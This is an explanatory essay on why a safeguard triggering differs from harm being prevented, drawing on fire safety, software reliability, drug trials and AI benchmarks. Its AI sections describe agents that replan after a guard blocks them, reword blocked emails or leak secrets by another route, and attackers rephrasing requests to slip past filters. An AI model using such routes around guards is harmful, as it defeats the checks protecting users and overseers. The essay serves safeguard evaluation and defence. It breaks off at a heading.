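# Verifying that safeguards triggered versus verifying that harm did not occur

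## From a safeguard's activation to a safe outcome

A safeguard is a mechanism meant to prevent or limit a particular harm. A smoke alarm, for example, is meant to prevent or limit death and injury by fire. Suppose an alarm detects smoke in an empty house and sounds as designed, and the house burns down. The alarm worked, but it made no difference to the outcome, because nobody was home to hear it or be harmed by the fire.

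Whether a safeguard activated and whether harm occurred are separate questions that need separate evidence. A safeguard activates when it performs its designed action, such as sounding, blocking, refusing or shutting down. An activation check is a test or record that shows whether it did so, such as a press of a smoke alarm's test button or a log of blocked messages. An outcome check shows whether the harm occurred, which after a fire means finding out what happened to the people. Activation checks are usually easier, and safety claims for chemical plants, medical devices, software and AI systems often rely on them. But even a simple device can activate much more often than it has its intended effect. In homes with smoke alarms on every floor, according to an old fact sheet from NFPA, the US fire-safety association, the alarms sounded in 37% of fires and alerted occupants in 15%.

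### The chain and its weak points

The chain of events from a danger to a possible injury has six stages: hazard, demand, detection, activation, effect and outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. A demand is an occasion on which harm would be likely unless the safeguard worked. AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary*, which chemical engineers use, also describes a demand as "an opportunity to act, and thus, to fail". For example, a kitchen stove is a hazard whenever people cook on it, but it places a demand on the smoke alarm only when a pan catches fire.

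Detection and activation are the safeguard's own part of the chain. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, a survey of how industries use the term, divides an active barrier into a sensor, a decision-making process and an action, any of which may be a machine or a person. Chambers (2016), an engineer at the UK's Health and Safety Laboratory, shortens the sequence to "detect – think – do" in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*. He adds that when companies claim an operator's check as a layer of protection, the claim often covers only detection. The effect is the change that activation should cause, such as gas ceasing to flow or people leaving the building. The outcome is whether harm then occurs.

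A hazard may never produce a demand, and a demand may not lead to harm because something the harm requires is missing. AIChE's glossary calls such a requirement an enabling condition. It is neither a failure nor a protection, but the sequence of events cannot end in harm without it. For example, someone's presence in the house is an enabling condition for a death by fire.

Detection fails when the sensor is in the wrong place. Sklet's example is a gas detector, whose reliability is the probability that it gives a signal if gas reaches it. A detector with perfect reliability by this measure can still miss a leak on the far side of the plant, because whether gas reaches a detector depends on the number, type and location of the detectors. Activation fails when a battery is flat, a valve has seized, or an operator sees the reading but has to deal with something else.

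A safeguard can activate without having its intended effect, which is easy to overlook. An emergency shutdown valve may close on every demand and still let gas through. In Sklet's terms, the leak lowers the valve's effectiveness but does not affect its reliability, the probability that it closes on demand. Sklet also explicitly ends the response time of a deluge system, which drenches a fire with water, when the system delivers the specified amount of water, not when the fire is out. The system can therefore meet its response-time requirement while the fire spreads. Robustness, another attribute, is the ability to keep functioning under the loads of an accident, and a test under normal conditions may reveal little about it.

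Even when a safeguard has its full intended effect, a safe outcome is not guaranteed. The valve may seal completely, but only after enough gas has escaped to cause an explosion, or the gas may be able to escape by another route.

Some safeguards, such as fences and fire-resistant walls, work continuously without sensing or deciding anything, so they have no activation to check. An inspector can examine only their condition and effect.

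Definitions of "safeguard" differ in whether a safeguard must have an effect. AIChE defines it as any device, system or action that interrupts the chain of events or mitigates the consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires only that it be intended to prevent harm. Read strictly, AIChE's wording would mean that the siren in the empty house was not a safeguard, since it interrupted nothing. The definition by intention suits verification better, because a definition that requires success assumes what verification is supposed to establish.

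### The same chain in AI systems

A large language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to write, summarise or translate. On its own it produces only text. An AI agent, usually built around such a model, can also use tools and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. It can create files, send messages, operate websites or, in some cases, move a robot.

Two safeguards on such systems, refusals and guards, are easy to confuse. A refusal is the model's statement that it will not do what the user asked, and developers train models to refuse harmful requests. A guard is a separate component that inspects the system's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares guards for agents that act in a simulated household, similarly distinguishes safety training,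 which changes the model, from guards, which monitor what passes through the model without changing it. Depending on its design, a guard may check the instruction and the camera image before the agent starts planning, the finished plan, or each movement just before the agent carries it out.

*OSGuard* (2026) describes a guard for agents that operate a computer. The guard receives the user's original instruction, the current screen and the agent's proposed action. It allows the action or blocks it as unsafe or unrelated to the task. If it blocks the action, it sends the agent a short explanation, and the agent proposes a different action from the same state.

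A block stops one action, but the demand for it may well remain. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that replans after a block may still arrive at an unsafe plan after repeated attempts. This matters for anyone who counts activations, because a log of that episode would contain several correct blocks followed by a harmful act.

Guards can also miss harm that results from an agent's failure to act. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) describes typical guard models as looking for actions that break a safety rule, such as passing a secret key to an unauthorized outside service. The paper itself studies obligations that agents leave unfulfilled. If an agent should have revoked a former employee's access but did not, a guard that only screens proposed actions has nothing to block.

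An outcome check for an agent would naturally examine the environment state, meaning the files, records, permissions and messages that exist after the agent has acted. When a model only answers questions, the harm comes later, from what a reader does with the answer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore separates evaluations of a model's outputs from evaluations of its influence on people and on connected systems. Whether a model will provide a piece of information is a separate question from whether that information helps a malicious person.

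### Four combinations of activation and harm

A safeguard either activates or does not, and harm either occurs or does not. The smoke alarm supplies an example of each combination.

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Activated** | The alarm wakes a family and they walk out. | The alarm wakes a family, but fire has already cut off the stairs. |
| **Not activated** | The battery is flat all year, and no fire starts. | The battery is flat, and a fire starts at night. |

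When a smoke alarm sounds and the family escapes, or when a fire starts while the battery is flat, checking whether the alarm sounded and checking whether the family was safe lead to the same conclusion. The checks disagree when the alarm sounds but a burning staircase traps the family. Someone who only checks whether the alarm sounded will record that night as a success. They will also look to improve the battery, which would have changed nothing, when a second way out might have helped. Similarly, a guard might block an AI agent's email containing a password, only for the agent to post the password on a public page.

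The year with the flat battery misleads in the opposite direction. Nobody was hurt, so the outcome check passes, but the household's record would have been just as good with a working alarm or with no alarm at all. When nothing happens that requires a safeguard to act, the absence of harm doesn't show whether it would have worked. The rarer such events are, the longer a broken safeguard can go unnoticed. Similarly, an AI guard that lets everything through will look as sound as a working one for as long as nobody attempts anything dangerous.

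A safeguard can also activate when there is no danger. In a survey that NFPA commissioned in 2010, roughly three in four respondents whose smoke alarm had sounded gave cooking as the reason. If a record shows only that the alarm sounded and nobody was hurt, such an event looks the same as a rescue. Crediting the alarm with preventing harm therefore requires knowing that there was a danger in the first place.

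### From activation rate to harm rate

A little arithmetic connects the two checks. Assume for the moment that every demand ends in harm unless the safeguard stops it, and call an activation effective if it does stop the demand. People then escape harm only when the safeguard activates and the activation is effective:

P(harm given demand) = 1 − P(activation given demand) × P(activation is effective)

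The last term is a share of the activations, so it excludes demands on which the safeguard did not activate. The two terms can therefore be multiplied without assuming that they are independent.

In a hypothetical case, a safeguard faces 1,000 demands, activates on 950 of them, and prevents harm in 90% of those activations. It prevents 855 harms, and the other 145 demands end in harm. The probability of harm given a demand is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. An activation check alone would yield the 95% activation rate, and a reader who mistook that for the rate of safe outcomes would expect 50 harms, about a third of the actual number.

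Of the 145 harms, 50 occurred when the safeguard never activated and 95 occurred even though it did, so nearly two thirds of the harmful cases count as successes under the activation check. Raising activation to 100% with effectiveness still at 90% would leave 100 harms, while raising effectiveness to 100% with activation still at 95% would leave only 50. This comparison helps decide where to spend effort, but it can't be made from the activation rate alone.

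Process engineers have a standard measure for the activation term, or rather for its complement. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, define the average probability of failure on demand as the average probability that a safety system cannot perform its specified function if a demand occurs. They take the average over the interval between two regular tests:

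PFDavg = (1/τ) ∫ PFD(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ

Here τ is the length of the interval and PFD(t) is the probability of failure at time t within it. Chambers gives the usual shortcut: multiply the rate of dangerous undetected failures by half the test interval. The interval is halved because a hidden fault can begin at any time between tests, so the chance that one is present climbs from around zero just after a test to its highest value just before the next. A device with 0.1 such faults a year and one test a year would have an average probability of failure of about 0.05, which corresponds to the 95% activation in the example. If the specified function is to close a valve, this figure excludes leaks through the closed valve.

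### Why the baseline is needed

Some of the demands that a safeguard fails to stop will usually cause no harm. Escaping vapour may not ignite, or may burn where nobody is standing. An agent may receive a malicious instruction that got past a guard and then fail to carry it out. Wang and colleagues therefore measure bypass and harm separately. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guard never intervenes, and the hazard success rate is the share in which the final state of the simulated house contains the harm the attacker wanted. They expect the hazard success rate to be lower in most cases, because an instruction that gets through does not always lead to a successful act.

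Without the assumption that every demand would otherwise end in harm, the number of stopped demands no longer equals the number of harms prevented. Estimating the harms prevented also requires a baseline, which is how much harm occurs under the same conditions without the safeguard. Suppose that 400 of the same 1,000 demands would end in harm without the safeguard. The safeguard stopped 855 demands, but it can have prevented at most 400 harms.

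The number of harms the safeguard prevented depends on which demands got through. If the 145 unstopped demands are a fair sample of the whole, 40% of them, or 58, end in harm, and the safeguard prevented 342 harms. If all 145 come from the 400 that would have ended in harm, the safeguard prevented only 255. This second case is a realistic worry where attackers pick their methods, because a filter may catch the clumsy attempts and miss the capable ones. If all 145 come from the 600 that would have ended harmlessly, no harm occurs and the safeguard prevented all 400. In all three cases, the activation rate is 95% and the effectiveness of an activation is 90%.

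An outcome check settles how much harm occurred. It does not by itself settle how much of the improvement belongs to the safeguard. A rate of 58 harms per 1,000 demands is a large achievement against a baseline of 400 and almost none against a baseline of 60. Harm prevented is the difference between the two counts:

harm prevented = harm without the safeguard − harm with the safeguard

Both counts have to come from the same conditions, or the difference will include the effects of whatever else changed. Wang and colleagues run the same agent with each guard and with no guard, on unsafe instructions under the same set of attacks. Plant engineers often cannot remove a safeguard and wait to see what happens, so they estimate the unprotected case. AIChE's glossary includes this case in its definition of severity, which is the maximum credible consequences assuming that no safeguards are in place.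 Evaluators of AI models use a related comparison, the uplift study, in which people attempt a task with and without access to a model. Because the evaluator removes the model rather than the safeguard, the difference measures how much the model adds to what people could already do.

A safeguard can also make the outcome worse. Sklet lists new hazards among the possible side effects of a safety barrier. For example, a door that locks automatically to keep out intruders may activate correctly for years and then trap someone in a fire.

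## Why activation is measured in place of harm, and when that is justified

Outcome checks measure what people care about, yet most evidence about safeguards comes from activation checks, for good reasons. Serious harm is usually rare, so a tester may wait years without seeing any. It can also come late. If a dust alarm in an asbestos plant fails, the workers may fall ill decades afterwards. The cause of an outcome is often hard to establish, because a family that escapes a fire may have been saved by the alarm, a barking dog or a neighbour. Testers also aren't allowed to set fire to an occupied house to find out whether its alarm saves the people inside.

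An activation check avoids these problems. Pressing a smoke alarm's test button takes seconds and hurts nobody, and a failed test points to the part that needs repair. A passed test proves much less than a failed one. For a safeguard that has to act, a failed test is close to conclusive evidence that it won't prevent harm, because an alarm that stays silent in thick smoke will not wake anyone.

### How many harm-free demands are enough

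A short calculation shows how much testing an outcome check needs when harm is rare. Suppose that each demand ends in harm with the same probability p, and that the demands are independent of one another. The probability of getting through n demands without any harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n harm-free demands can ask how high p could be before such a run became implausible. By the usual 95% standard, the limit is the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5% chance:

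(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If no harm occurs in n independent demands, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harm per demand is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands end in harm, a tester therefore needs about 300,000 demands in a row without harm. This would take more than eight years at 100 demands a day, and 300,000 years at one demand a year. If one demand ends in harm, the upper bound on the harm rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of demands, and the tester needs about 470,000 demands in total.

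By the same rule, 60 activations in a row show that a safeguard activates on at least 95% of demands. This takes fewer trials only because 95% is a much weaker claim. If every demand would otherwise end in harm, a safeguard that fails to activate on one demand in 20 cannot keep the rate of harm below 1 in 100,000. Showing that it fails to activate on fewer than 1 in 100,000 would again take 300,000 trials. The advantage of the activation check is that each trial is easier to run, because an engineer can blow artificial smoke into a detector repeatedly, whereas an outcome check needs real danger.

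The rule also assumes that future demands will resemble those in the test, which may not be true if attackers improve. And 300,000 variations on a single attack are far fewer than 300,000 independent demands.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars, with each mile as a trial. On US roads in 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles (3 divided by the 2013 rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

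That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, the developer would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. If the cars were only 5% better, it would need 215 billion miles. The human death rate would also change during that time. In 1994 there were 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, so a car slightly safer than human drivers that year would have been much less safe than human drivers in 2013.

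### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

Some safety requirements are far stricter than human drivers' safety record. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. The average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but according to the paper, budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. A single failure would also give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

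Butler and Finelli then examine several ways around the problem. One is to remove faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, the probability that one program failed on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to under 0.001 after the sixth. They fit a line to this trend on a logarithmic scale and extend it to the required rate. By this estimate, testers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the times range from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continues unchanged.

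Another way is to test faster than real time, which works for a system that receives inputs slowly. If a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is 16 days. But flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is little waiting time to cut out. The tester also has to decide whether each output was correct, which may take longer than producing it.

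A third way is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But to confirm independence, testers would have to measure how often versions fail together, and those joint failures are as rare as the system failures they could not measure. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting a century would most likely reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the failure rate several hundredfold.

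The independence assumption also failed when Knight and Leveson tested it. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions failed independently. An engineer who multiplies the failure rates of two safeguards to get the failure rate of the pair makes the same assumption.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They ask what a person should believe after watching a system run without failure for a time t₀. For someone who starts with no opinion about its reliability, they derive the probability that it will run for a further time t:

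P(no failure during a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Without other grounds for confidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a one-in-two chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of running another million. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require observing a billion first.

Those other grounds would have to be very strong. If the target is a million hours and the test lasts only 1,000, the observer essentially has to believe that the system meets the target before the test begins. A company's record offers limited help. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all ten of its projects, and nobody knew anything about the method beforehand, the expected chance of success on the eleventh is 11/12. A good record and a long test together are better than either alone, but Littlewood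 and Strigini expect no dramatic gain.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that requirements of one failure in a billion hours are not absurd. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, that rate would still mean about a one in ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and the system is only one of many on board.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), after computing had become much cheaper. Simulation had made very long tests feasible, and the weak point was now the oracle, which decides whether a test has passed. If the oracle accepts wrong answers, a million more passes add little confidence. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who had credited them with a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, explaining that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing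 budget.

These arguments weaken the case for activation checks as well as outcome checks. If the program that controls an emergency shutdown fails to respond, that is an activation failure, and testing alone cannot show that it happens less than once in a billion hours. Activation checks are most useful for more modest claims, where a few thousand inexpensive trials are enough to establish whether a device works at all and roughly how often it fails.

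### When the detector also does the counting

Deployed systems may face enough demands within days to satisfy the rule of three. For example, an AI chat service with millions of users can quickly receive 300,000 dangerous requests. But the rule is valid only if harms are counted correctly, and the count often comes from the safeguard itself.

Suppose users send a chat service 1,000 dangerous requests in a month. A guard recognises and blocks 950, and the model answers the other 50. If the company counts only the requests the guard recognised as dangerous, its log will record 950 dangerous requests, 950 blocks and no harm. The other 50 will look like ordinary conversations. Now suppose attackers learn new phrasing and the guard recognises only 600 of the 1,000. The block rate will still be 100%, because the count leaves out every request the guard missed. A manager might even take the drop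 from 950 to 600 as a sign that fewer people were trying.

To find harm the detector misses, the company needs a second method that doesn't share the detector's weaknesses, because more data of the same kind would pass through the same detector. Trained reviewers could read a random sample of the conversations the guard let through. By the rule of three, if they find nothing harmful in 3,000 conversations, the rate among those let through is probably below 1 in 1,000, which would still allow up to 1,000 harmful conversations in every million. A second AI model may be a poor substitute for the reviewers if it was trained like the guard and misses the same phrasing.

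Records kept by people also have gaps. Kalra and Paddock cite 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles on US roads, but put the total, including unreported crashes, at about 382. Minor crashes may go unreported, while deaths rarely do, so the completeness of an outcome record can depend on the kind of harm.

### Surrogate endpoints and Prentice's criteria

The same US figures contain about 170 reported crashes for every death. A developer whose 100 cars had no crashes could show within a month that they crash no more often than human drivers, but showing the same for deaths would take years. This is a reason to use crashes as a proxy for deaths. However, crashes could fall while deaths rose if the cars avoided most scrapes in car parks and were still bad at recognising pedestrians in the dark.

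Medical researchers face this choice whenever they test a drug against a disease that kills slowly. They often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, instead of the outcome that matters to patients. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed defining a surrogate as valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Informed decision-making*, a review of methods for licensing new treatments, calls this definition a ground-breaking first step.

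*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, gives the criteria in a form that researchers can check with data from a trial:

1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. Once the analysis adjusts for the surrogate, no significant effect of the treatment on the true outcome remains.

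The requirement that no effect remains is the most demanding. In Prentice's notation it is:

λ_T(t | S(t), Z) = λ_T(t | S(t))

Here λ_T is the rate at which the true outcome, such as death, occurs at time t among patients who have not yet had it. S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to that time, and Z is the treatment group. Two patients with the same surrogate history must have the same predicted risk, even if only one of them received the drug. The surrogate must therefore capture the drug's entire effect on the outcome.

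A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is not enough to justify measuring the surrogate instead. In a hypothetical trial, 10% of untreated patients with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 4% of those without them. A drug reduces the share of patients with extra beats from 80% to 20%. If the drug did nothing else, the overall death rate would fall from 8.8% to 5.2%. But suppose it also raises every treated patient's risk by six percentage points through some other effect. Among treated patients, 16% of those with extra beats and 10% of those without would then die, for an overall death rate of 11.2%. Extra beats still predict a higher risk of death among both treated and untreated patients, even though the drug that reduces them increases deaths.

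A surrogate must be measurable in both groups being compared. Activation therefore cannot be the surrogate when comparing houses with alarms to houses without them, but it can be when comparing two safeguards. If a company replaces a guard with a stricter one, the share of dangerous requests blocked is a good surrogate as long as harm depends only on whether a request was blocked, not on which guard blocked it. It is a bad surrogate if the stricter guard annoys people so much that they move to an unguarded service.

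### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The hypothetical drug resembles real drugs given to heart attack survivors. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, which may cause extra beats that start in the lower chambers. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. Doctors therefore had a plausible reason to suppress them with drugs. *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes* reports that hospitals treated extra beats for two decades without evidence that this helped patients.

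The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) finally tested the idea. Its investigators recruited people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. They first checked that one of the trial drugs could suppress a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* summarises the main comparison, in which 755 patients received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo.

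The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of ten months of follow-up. By then, 63 patients on a drug and 26 on placebo had died. Patients on the drugs had roughly two and a half times the risk of death from any cause (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and 3.6 times the risk of death from a disturbed heart rhythm (1.7 to 7.9). The drugs had passed their activation check in these patients, but they caused more of the deaths that doctors wanted to prevent.

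*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the additional deaths to scars in the heart muscle and a poor blood supply that remained after the heart attacks. Encainide and flecainide slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In damaged muscle, a slowed signal can circle a scar and set off a dangerous new rhythm. The drugs thus affected the risk of death in a way that the count of extra beats didn't capture, which violates Prentice's requirement that no effect remain after adjustment.

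Researchers disagree about the wider lesson of CAST. Many cite it as proof that doctors should trust trials over reasoning from mechanisms. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, the philosopher Holman instead blames the financial interests of drug companies and does not conclude that reasoning from mechanisms is unreliable in general. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes guidelines for extending the result to forms of heart disease that the trial did not include. Neither objection undermines the central comparison. Both also suggest that outcome evidence, like evidence about activation, is most reliable for the conditions under which it was collected.

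Harm is sometimes common enough to count directly, as it was in CAST. About 3.5% of the placebo group died within the short follow-up, so 1,498 patients were enough to reveal a large difference in deaths. The rule of three is a good reason to rely on a proxy when harm occurs once in 100,000 demands, but not when it occurs once in 30.

### What later work requires, and the cost of waiting

Later statisticians have kept Prentice's basic idea but rarely use his criteria as a practical test. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls his main requirement very high and probably unrealistic, and *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* calls the definition sound but impractical for most trials.

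Part of the difficulty is statistical. A trial may find no significant effect after adjusting for the surrogate because it had too few patients to detect one. The criteria also require evidence that the treatment improves the true outcome, so researchers need an outcome trial before they can approve the surrogate. The surrogate then saves time only for the next treatment, and researchers have to argue that this treatment works in the same way. The multiple sclerosis study found that relapses in the first year were a full surrogate for lasting disability over two years in patients who took natalizumab, but a drug with a different mechanism would need its own evidence.

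A later method, principal stratification, compares what would happen to the same people with and without the treatment. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so researchers must estimate the comparison. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for planning trials, lists two requirements for a valid surrogate under this method. The treatment must not affect the true outcome in people whose surrogate it leaves unchanged, which statisticians call causal necessity. The surrogate must also predict the true outcome well in future settings. The hypothetical heart drug fails on causal necessity because it raised the risk of death even in patients whose extra beats it left unchanged.

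Another common approach is to pool many trials and ask whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. An evaluator can easily do the same for safeguards by running several guards against the same attacks and checking whether those that block more attacks also allow less harm. Wang and colleagues collected the kind of data this comparison needs when they recorded both bypasses and completed hazards for each guard in their simulated household. A handful of guards would give only a rough answer, though, and attackers may later find methods that change the relationship between blocking and harm.

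The strongest reply to these demands is that people also die while we wait for outcomes. Kalra and Paddock warn that a test may fail to show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, even when they are, and that people would then go on dying in avoidable crashes. By their figures, 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, and about 6,500 fewer would have died if cars with a 20% lower death rate had done all the driving. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that early deployment might help the technology improve faster and so save more lives overall, although a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

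If the cars instead had a death rate 20% higher, using them everywhere would cause about 6,500 more deaths a year, and the loss might go unnoticed for some time if the proxy looked good. The reply is therefore persuasive only if a mistake would be discovered and could be reversed. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators review as evidence arrives. Under that approach, a proxy can justify limited first use, but continued use depends on the count of actual harms. Hospitals relied on a proxy alone when they suppressed extra heartbeats for two decades without an outcome trial.

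The justification also depends on how well people understand the path from the proxy to the outcome. When a pipe carrying toxic gas has only one exit, completely closing the valve on that exit is nearly the same as preventing the harm. But a drug that acts on the whole heart can affect survival in many ways besides the one its makers intended. Safeguards on general-purpose AI systems are more like the drug, because a user they block can rephrase the request, split it into harmless-looking parts or go elsewhere.

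### Refusal rates in AI safety benchmarks

AI developers often report safety using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. A common score is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and argues that their users mistake such scores for real-world outcomes.

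The reviewers searched a large preprint library and the proceedings of major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They looked for papers whose title or abstract contained the word "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy", and checked by hand that each one introduced a safety benchmark. Two reviewers first classified ten benchmarks to settle how to apply the categories. The team then divided the work, and a second person checked each classification. The team found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks, and continued to 210 to make sure.

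| Feature | Benchmarks (of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use fixed, predefined test data | 186 | 89% |
| Test only for known types of risk | 170 | 81% |
| Use pass-or-fail proportions as the main or only measure | 166 | 79% |
| Test single exchanges in isolation | 143 | 68% |
| Base definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| State which risks they cover | 72 | 34% |
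| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

Yu and colleagues describe the typical score as a proxy of a proxy. Benchmark designers first use a set of prompts to represent a broad idea such as safety, then reduce a model's behaviour on those prompts to a number. Each step can lose part of what matters. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, nobody knows whether users see about half as much harmful text, because few benchmark designers have compared their scores with anything outside the test. Another AI model or an automated labelling tool typically judges each answer, so the judgments are also in doubt.

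The figures support some of these criticisms better than others. They show clearly that most designers use simple tests with narrow coverage. They are weaker evidence of how common each problem is, because the reviewers stopped when they saw no new patterns. That is a sensible way to find which kinds of problem exist, but a weaker way to estimate their frequency, and the reviewers call the exact counts indicative. They also did not count how many benchmark papers present a refusal rate as a real-world outcome, and instead support that criticism with examples and measurement theory. The criticism does not apply to designers who openly say that a score covers only refusals under test conditions.

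A refusal rate does not reflect how often users raise a subject. On the AIR 2024 benchmark, the older model GPT-4 Turbo refused 65% of prompts about sexual content and 68% of prompts about violence and extremism, so it looked about equally safe on both. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of prompts it did not refuse by how often each subject comes up in WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot exchanges. Sexual content made up 5.93% of the queries there, and violence and extremism 0.79%. The estimated rates of exposure were 2.06% and 0.25% of all queries, about an eightfold difference. The calculation assumes that the benchmark prompts resemble what real users ask and that every answer other than a refusal is harmful.

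A more recent example in the same review concerns teenagers who ask chatbots for help with their mental health. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues estimate that the OpenAI model's potential for harm was still about 14 times as large, mainly because many more teenagers use it.

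Yu and colleagues also try to estimate the financial loss from one kind of failure. In their benchmark, prompts designed to get round GPT-4 Turbo's safety training obtained copyrighted material in 0.6% of attempts. They multiply this by the share of real queries that use such prompts (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (about 0.2%), the number of queries on a medium-sized service (about 3.65 million a year) and a typical award of damages ($31,591), which gives a loss on the order of $10,000 a year. Only the 0.6% comes from the benchmark, and several of the other numbers are also proxies. The chance of a lawsuit, for instance, is the number of US copyright cases divided by a rough count of takedown notices. They offer the total as an illustration, and an outcome check would have to count actual infringements and losses.

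## How a safety case gets from a working safeguard to acceptable risk

A developer who reports that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests usually wants to justify a decision, such as releasing the model. To do that, the developer also needs a reason to believe that a model with this refusal rate will cause little harm. A safety case sets out that reason as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

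A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "this system will leak fewer than one medical record a year". Evidence may include test results, records of use and expert judgments. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Authors usually start with one broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until they reach claims that somebody can check.

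### From a passed test to an acceptable risk

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to answer patients' emails. The agent can read medical records, and a guard is meant to block any email that would send one patient's details to someone else. Before launch, testers write 600 emails that would leak details, and the guard blocks them all. By the rule of three, the guard probably misses fewer than 1 in 200 such emails. The clinic concludes that the residual risk (the risk that remains with the guard in place) is acceptable.

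The conclusion may be correct, but it depends on assumptions that the test did not examine.

| Assumption | How it could be false at the clinic | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The test covers the threats that matter. | The testers used names and diagnoses, but the agent can also attach scans. | A list of everything the agent can read, compared with the test emails |
| The test conditions resemble real use. | The testers wrote in English, but many patients do not. | A test on a sample of real correspondence |
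| An activation has its intended effect. | The guard blocks an email, and the agent sends a reworded version. | A review of everything the agent sent after each block |
| The harm has no other route. | The agent also writes notes in a calendar that other patients can open. | A check of the environment state, including the calendar |

The clinic also needs to know how often the agent will try to send such an email. A guard that misses 1 in 200 attempts would let through one leak every 20 years if the agent made 10 attempts a year, but 50 leaks every year if it made 10,000. Somebody then has to decide how many leaks are acceptable, because testing the guard can't determine that.

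Small doubts about the assumptions add up. If the clinic's manager is 90% sure of each of the four, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 40%, the sum of four 10% chances. The manager's confidence that all four are true should therefore be between 60% and 90%, depending on how much the doubts overlap. In a safety case with 20 such claims, the authors would have to be 99.5% sure of each to guarantee 90% confidence that all of them are true.

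One confirmed leak proves that some residual risk exists, however well the guard did in testing. But to show that leaks are rare, the clinic has to check the whole system, because information could leak through the calendar every week even if none ever leaked through outgoing emails.

### Evidence that could change the conclusion

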